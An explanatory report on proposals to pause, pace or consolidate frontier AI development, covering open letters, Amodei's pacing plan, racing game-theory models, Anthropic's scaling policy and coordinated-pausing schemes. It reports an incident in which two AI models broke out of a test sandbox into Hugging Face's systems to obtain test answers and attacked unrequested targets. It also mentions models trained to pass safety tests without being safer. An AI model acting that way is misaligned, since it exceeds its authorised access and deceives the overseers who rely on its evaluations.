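# Pausing frontier AI development and merging its developers: feasibility and effects on safety

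## What a pause or a merger of developers would mean

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary stop to a specified part of the work, most often the training of models above a set size or ability. A merger of developers, also called consolidation, combines several of the organisations doing this work into fewer projects or a single one. People who propose either idea usually complain that a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, so any company that stops to make a system safe risks losing ground to one that does not. A pause would require all the competitors to stop together, while a merger would reduce the number of competitors or end the competition altogether.

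A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, still often called xAI. Microsoft and younger firms such as Thinking Machines also train their own models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Firms catch up or fall behind, so an agreement that lists its parties by name may soon be out of date.

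### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing. The developer has the model predict the next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This runs for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP.

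The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights toward whatever scored well. For example, the model might have to write a program that passes a list of checks. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line, get much of their skill from this stage. However, the method rewards what the grader measures, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

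The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and for alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. Staff often use the model for some time before customers get it, including to write code for the next one. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights, after which nobody can recall them. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may go back to reinforcement learning several times.

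A pause could stop any of these stages, and the choice matters because harm can come before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarised OpenAI's first account, which said the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that only held back releases would not have applied to it.

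The break-in is the standard example of loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it in time. Misuse can happen even when a model follows instructions, if a person asks it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could make both problems arrive faster than anyone can study them. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to give control to such a process unless the system is clearly aligned.

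### From a company's own delay to a single project

The mildest measure is for a single company to hold back a model or stop a training run until a problem is fixed. The company doesn't need anyone else's consent, and its decision doesn't bind other developers. OpenAI took a version of this measure for about two weeks in the summer of 2026.

Under pacing, developers would keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A pacing rule could cap the yearly growth of training compute or require a minimum testing period between models. It would do little unless most of the leading developers followed it, since the others would move ahead.

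A pause can also depend on test results. The parties set a capability threshold in advance, a measured level of ability at which work must stop until better safeguards exist. Nolan reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the level labeled "critical" in its safety policy until it can build better controls. A law or an agreement could apply the same kind of rule to every developer. How well the rule worked would depend heavily on who ran the tests and who interpreted the results.

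A moratorium by treaty would take the decision to pause away from companies. Governments would forbid training above a set threshold, for a fixed term or until stated conditions are met, and would need a way to inspect each other's data centres.

Consolidation changes who does the work. Two companies might merge voluntarily, if their owners and the competition authorities allowed it. A government might combine its country's developers into one national project, or several governments might set up an international one. These arrangements take away the most independence from developers, which puts them at the strong end of the range, but they are not necessarily the slowest. A single national project with a foreign rival could well move faster than the companies it replaced. Unlike a pause, a merger reduces the number of developers without limiting the work itself, so anyone who wants it to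 slow development has to explain why the merged project would choose to go slower.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post published on 22 May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders, describes both routes. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI at human level across the board. They wrote that the leading efforts would need some degree of coordination, and gave two examples. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbs many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree among themselves to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They added that the world would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with authority over any effort above a threshold of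 capability or computing power. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable.

Altman and his colleagues did not want to stop development. They argued that the benefits were too large, that such systems cost less to build every year, and that the number of builders was growing. Halting all of them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail. Their post gives no figure for the yearly limit and no design for the joint project, but it is evidence that both ideas came from within the industry.

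### The letters of 2023, 2025 and 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit.

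The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. In the letter, the institute also cited OpenAI in support of a pause. OpenAI had written that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and the institute said that point had come.

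More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no such pause followed. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, spending vast sums on infrastructure for larger models. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reported that his colleague Max Tegmark nevertheless counted the letter a success because it had helped make the worry respectable. That is a fair claim about public debate, but an appeal from many eminent people did not get developers to stop.

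Later in 2023, the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for anyone to stop development. The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

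Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, political strategist Steve Bannon and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories of the call for a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and counted five Nobel laureates. The number of signatories later passed 71,000.

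Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no end date and no technical threshold such as "more powerful than GPT-4". It would ban a kind of system that nobody had yet built. That makes the ban easy to support but hard to apply, because a regulator would have to decide which training run would lead to such a system. The statement also doesn't specify who would declare that a scientific consensus exists.

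Employees of frontier AI companies signed the third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was published on 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society may need the option to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development", and did not ask any company to slow down now.

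The list began with 1,134 names and grew to 1,324, according to Willison. It includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, and notes that senior people signed at much higher rates and that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

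Seventy of the early signers added comments, and they disagree about nearly everything except the wish for an option:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, could imagine needing an indefinite ban in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
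- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI insisted that the United States keep its edge. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown or pause "concentrate power" in a few hands.

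Drago's worry applies with even more force to a merger, which none of the three letters requests.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". That fits the text, though Gao and several others plainly wanted some kind of slowdown soon. The loose wording attracted people who would not have signed a stronger letter, but it also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, called the statement "softpedaling" in remarks that thezvi quotes. He said a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean today's security problems or the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. The signatures show wide support for being able to slow or pause development, but they are much weaker evidence of when anyone would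 do so.

### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, one of the signatories went further. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

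His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside the company, continuing access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* adds that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops.
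2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected legal obstacles to some of this and wanted government support.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as they can, with proper attention to how hard compliance is to verify.

The other two steps depend on the first, because a company's promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't see whether the company keeps it.

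Amodei does not want a pause. He wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm it. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. In 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November sequel that also outlines principles for legislation, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

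In practice, pacing and pausing differ less than this suggests. If a company's evaluators are not satisfied with a model, the company would presumably have to wait, which amounts to a pause for that model. The difference is that work continues under pacing unless a check fails, whereas a pause lasts until someone has made the case for resuming.

Rivals answered within a day or so. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. In a second post, quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he said the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Musk, the best-known business signatory of the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right", endorsing an essay that dismisses that letter. His company also sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, as International Business Times points out.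 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the direction correct, said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Only Altman made a specific commitment in his reply, on evaluator access, and none of the three said how fast development should go.

Critics distrusted the companies asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race is likely to produce bad outcomes but asked whether the industry should police itself, and observed that the company calling for a slower race was winning it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the request to relax competition rules "a cartel by any other name". The investor David Sacks asked why the companies needed the government at all. If they did not want to build superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest course was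 to agree not to build it. The July signatories had already answered this objection, arguing that no company can risk being the first to slow down.

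## Why competing developers do not slow down alone

The July signatories argued that no company can risk being the first to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already put this argument into a small mathematical model. In the model, several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI, and the paper works out how much safety each team would give up to win.

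### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s; otherwise, there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

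Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by cutting safety unless

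s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So a leader that wants to stay in front can afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more. (If its lead is at least as large as e, it can afford total safety.)

In an example with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader starts at a safety level of s = 0.4. The follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth almost 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.2. So the follower cuts its precautions, the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead, and this continues until the leader is down to 0.2. The follower then gets 0.1 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.2 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would let the leader stay at s = 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

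Both teams would be better off if both chose total safety. The leader would still win, and the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, five times what each gets in the example. But if the leader chose total safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.9, which would make the race worth nearly 0.9 to the follower instead of 0.5.

These numbers are only illustrations. Δ is on the same scale as s, so with a lead of 0.1, the leader could add a tenth of the full range of precautions before losing first place to a rival that added none of them. There is no obvious way to convert a lead in months to that scale.

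Armstrong and his colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if that figure exceeds 1. Extra teams lower s because a team in a crowded field will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by making its own unlikely victory more dangerous. Putting e = 0.5 and μ = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

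| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. This is because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

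The more surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know how far each of them has got. A team that knows its rival is just ahead also knows how little safety it would have to give up to overtake. This seems to weaken the case for having outside evaluators report each company's progress, but the result assumes that teams move only once, whereas real developers watch each other's releases and adjust.

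More recent work keeps the basic mechanism. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. It also separates the race to be first from two other reasons to hurry: firms value early profits more than later ones, and others bear part of the risk firms create. Those reasons could remain even if the rivalry ended.

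### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the signatories' problem a prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual name for it. In this dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other side races. The only equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone, is for both to race.

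A more hopeful possibility is that the race is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In this game, each side would rather stop if it were sure the other would stop too, and it races only because it fears the other will race. The game has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, because the race is dangerous even for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives illustrative payoffs for the same idea. If both sides hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets something between 0 and 3. The lone racer gets 3 rather than 5 because it may lose control of what it builds.

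Changing that payoff from 3 to 6 turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a developer expects to happen if it wins unopposed. A developer will see winning as worth racing for if it is confident of controlling its own AI, and otherwise as a risk it could avoid.

The incentive to race also depends on how bad it is to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A larger W makes losing worse, as greater enmity does. If W is small, a country has less reason to accept the dangers of a race, and the paper argues that self-interest could then favour a moratorium on superintelligence.

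The signatories' argument fits both games, since slowing down alone is a bad idea in either. The games differ in whether a company would keep racing after all its rivals had verifiably stopped. Altman told reporters in July that pacing is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios, which sounds like an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to call for everyone to slow down and then quietly keep racing, so public statements don't show which game the companies are in.

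Even in an assurance game, a developer needs a fair amount of trust in its rival before it stops. Suppose each developer gets 5 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is the better choice only if p is above one half. Many developers won't be that confident if they can't see their rival's work.

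*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government telling them to. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

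The firms race when that risk is low. At intermediate levels, they might either race or pace themselves under the same conditions, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Faster progress on safety and a greater willingness to wait for profits also make pacing easier to sustain.

The risk of disaster may need to be high before pacing benefits competing firms. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If two evenly matched firms race at full speed instead of keeping level with safety, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). They do better by pacing only if the effective risk of disaster is at least that large. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.4 a year, the threshold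 is 0.2, or roughly a one-in-five chance of disaster every year.

Most people would want the firms to slow down long before that. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as a cost, and they note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to hold back. Their model still explains how executives could sincerely fear a disaster yet keep racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which the unsafe choice earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did, but the risk of disaster built up over the whole race. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, while two who never chose it could expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The pair therefore did better on average by always choosing safety if the final risk exceeded about 13%. The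 paper reports that falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices, much as it did the follower in the 2013 model.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong on the effect of information. In their model, a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break a tacit truce. Armstrong's teams move once, so they can use what they learn only to undercut each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond to cheating. Frontier developers release models every few months, which makes them more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so that paper is probably the better guide to whether embedded evaluators would help.

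### How large the leads are

In both models, a leader has more room for caution when it is further ahead, but the leading American companies are close together. Benchmark scores, converted into months, show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were never more than about six or seven months behind the frontier between early 2024 and February 2026. At its best, each was ahead of the frontier or within about a month of it. Meta has at times been more than a year and a half behind.

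Most estimates put China's developers further back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

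Stanford University's AI Index, however, described the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). These findings may be less contradictory than they sound, since a small difference in score can still take months to close. Estimates of the lag also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models arrive in jumps, so comparing a trailing model with the next frontier model above it gives a different lag from comparing it with the next one below. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines and measure the distance between them.

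The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, is shorter still. Epoch AI estimated that it has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's eight-month estimate was also for an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the difference between the two figures gives some idea of how uncertain these estimates are.

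On these figures, a leading American company that paused alone for six months, the length the 2023 letter proposed for all developers, would probably lose its place to another American company. It could also lose most of its lead over China. A delay of a few weeks would be much less likely to have either effect.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic promised to stop on its own if necessary but later changed its mind, which makes it a useful test of the theory. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the promise covered deployment as well as development.

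Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

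The new policy still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay its own as needed to match them.

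The first promise is close to the rule s = Δ/e, under which a developer with a lead can use it for safety. The second is how a player behaves in an assurance game. Neither covers a close race against a less cautious competitor. Because leads are only a few months, that is where a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic (2026) lists an April revision clarifying that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to doing so.

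The case only partly supports the theory. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that no developer had yet paused and been overtaken by careless rivals, so it was acting on a forecast. In a post explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competitors. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

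Anthropic has not always waited for others to slow down first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose by roughly 7%. This is consistent with the racing model, in which a leader can delay somewhat without losing its lead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that by dropping the promise, Anthropic broke commitments people had relied on and made later trust harder to build, both between companies and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the revision at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake. He may be right, but in an assurance game each side's willingness to stop depends on believing the other's word, and Anthropic had just shown that its word could change under competitive pressure.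 thezvi credited the company for saying so in advance.

### Whether a leader can pull the others up

Anthropic's main reply is that competition can also improve safety, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". If a leading company shows that a precaution is practical, and talented people and customers prefer companies that take it, rivals have a commercial reason to copy it. In the terms of the 2013 model, some precautions would then help a team to win rather than only hold it back.

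Amodei wrote in November that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He conceded that this strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

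There is some evidence that one developer's safety policies influence competitors and lawmakers. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those laws, and thezvi agrees that Anthropic's example led the two rivals to write theirs.

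thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, nevertheless thinks the strategy is a bad bargain. In his reply to Amodei on 2 December, he wrote that Anthropic is running two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices, and draws other companies into both. That might be worthwhile if the safety practices at the top were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also seized on Amodei's admission that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could set an example from second place and put less pressure on everyone else to speed up.

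He had a smaller doubt about the hiring story. An applicant may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, and a rival who hears about it may then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. He still thought the effects were usually good.

Amodei's mechanism is most convincing for precautions that cost little compared with the recruits, customers or goodwill they bring. It is much harder to persuade a competitor to accept a long delay. Anthropic's own policy makes a similar distinction. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" its models to do so.

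## What a pause would stop, and when it would end

Anthropic's policy lets the company decide what a delay covers and when it ends. An agreement among several developers would have to settle both points in advance by specifying what to measure, which work must stop, which exceptions to allow and what condition must be met before work can resume. People have proposed several such rules, but a determined developer could get around each of them in a different way.

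### A cap on training compute

The simplest rule forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. A developer knows roughly how much computing a run will need before starting it, so the cap can stop a model before it is built. Smaller models stay legal, and people can keep using all existing models. Detecting secret runs is a separate problem that mostly requires tracking chips and data centres.

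A fixed cap on training computation would weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said that the cost of a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of roughly four each year. Suppose a treaty fixes the cap at 10^27 operations and the whole saving comes from better algorithms. After one year, a developer at the cap could train a model that would have needed 4 × 10^27 operations when the treaty began. After three years, it could train one that would have needed 64 × 10^27. To hold the best permitted model at the same level, governments would have to cut the cap by three quarters every year.

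The real erosion might be slower, because part of the saving may come from cheaper chips, which don't affect a limit counted in operations. It would still be large. According to *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, software improvements, from better training algorithms to better tools around a model, may have driven about half of the AI progress of the preceding five years. That share could now be growing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

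A developer could also use its computing power where the cap doesn't apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities increasingly come from this software and the computing power used to run them. Unless the rule covers every stage of training, a developer might also stop pretraining just below the cap and use its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could easily keep such criteria up to date. They favor regulating large developers as companies instead, though this wouldn't specify what those companies must stop doing.

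Lawmakers already use compute thresholds to decide which models or developers must follow safety rules, but not to forbid training. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, complained that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, when real frontier runs use about 10^27. As developers spend more, a fixed threshold brings more ordinary models under the rules, whereas a fixed cap on training allows increasingly capable ones.

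### A pause when a model fails a test

A rule can also leave compute alone and respond to what a model is able to do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out such a scheme for GovAI. Unlike the open letter of that year, it would stop nothing until a test found something dangerous. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
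2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached a set safety threshold.

The pause would cover training (including fine-tuning), deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should also stop doing that research. Work on dissimilar models could continue. They also said that participating developers should never publish the weights of frontier models, so that the developers could still cut off access.

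They described four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to start and end a pause:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
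| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett preferred all the other options to voluntary pausing. Under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty instead of pausing, and the contract might break competition law. They thought a shared auditor best balanced the benefit to society with what companies might accept, and they wanted a legal requirement eventually.

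The scheme depends on two definitions that it leaves open. It does not specify how badly a model must do to fail, only that the threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive. It also does not define when two models are similar, though it mentions architecture, size, training data and compute. A broad definition of similarity could halt the whole frontier after a single failure, while a narrow one might stop only the company that reported it. In a survey cited in the proposal, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that figure doesn't show how many would still agree once the threshold was specified.

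They were frank about how companies could abuse or evade the scheme:

- A developer might train its model to pass the tests without making it any safer. Secret test questions and long tests involving people would make this harder.
- The model that the auditor tests may not be the one customers get. This happened with GPT-4, which OpenAI changed between the audit and the release.
- Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so permitted work could push capabilities forward during the pause. Alaga and Schuett suggested limiting the data and compute for such work and setting a maximum acceptable gain.
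- A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back, and a trailing company could do the same to catch up.

They also warned that some tests are themselves dangerous, because the tester has to draw out the feared behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in began during such a test, so a pause triggered by the test's result would have come after the harm.

### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

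Amodei's proposed waiting period has a fixed length, so it avoids some of these arguments about test scores. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the waiting period a small first step.

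Amodei wants the law to require a longer pause of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It would apply to any significantly more capable frontier model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that a government agency could extend the pause substantially and that the exceptions for safety work would be narrow. The developer could still sell the model during the pause if it satisfied the other rules.

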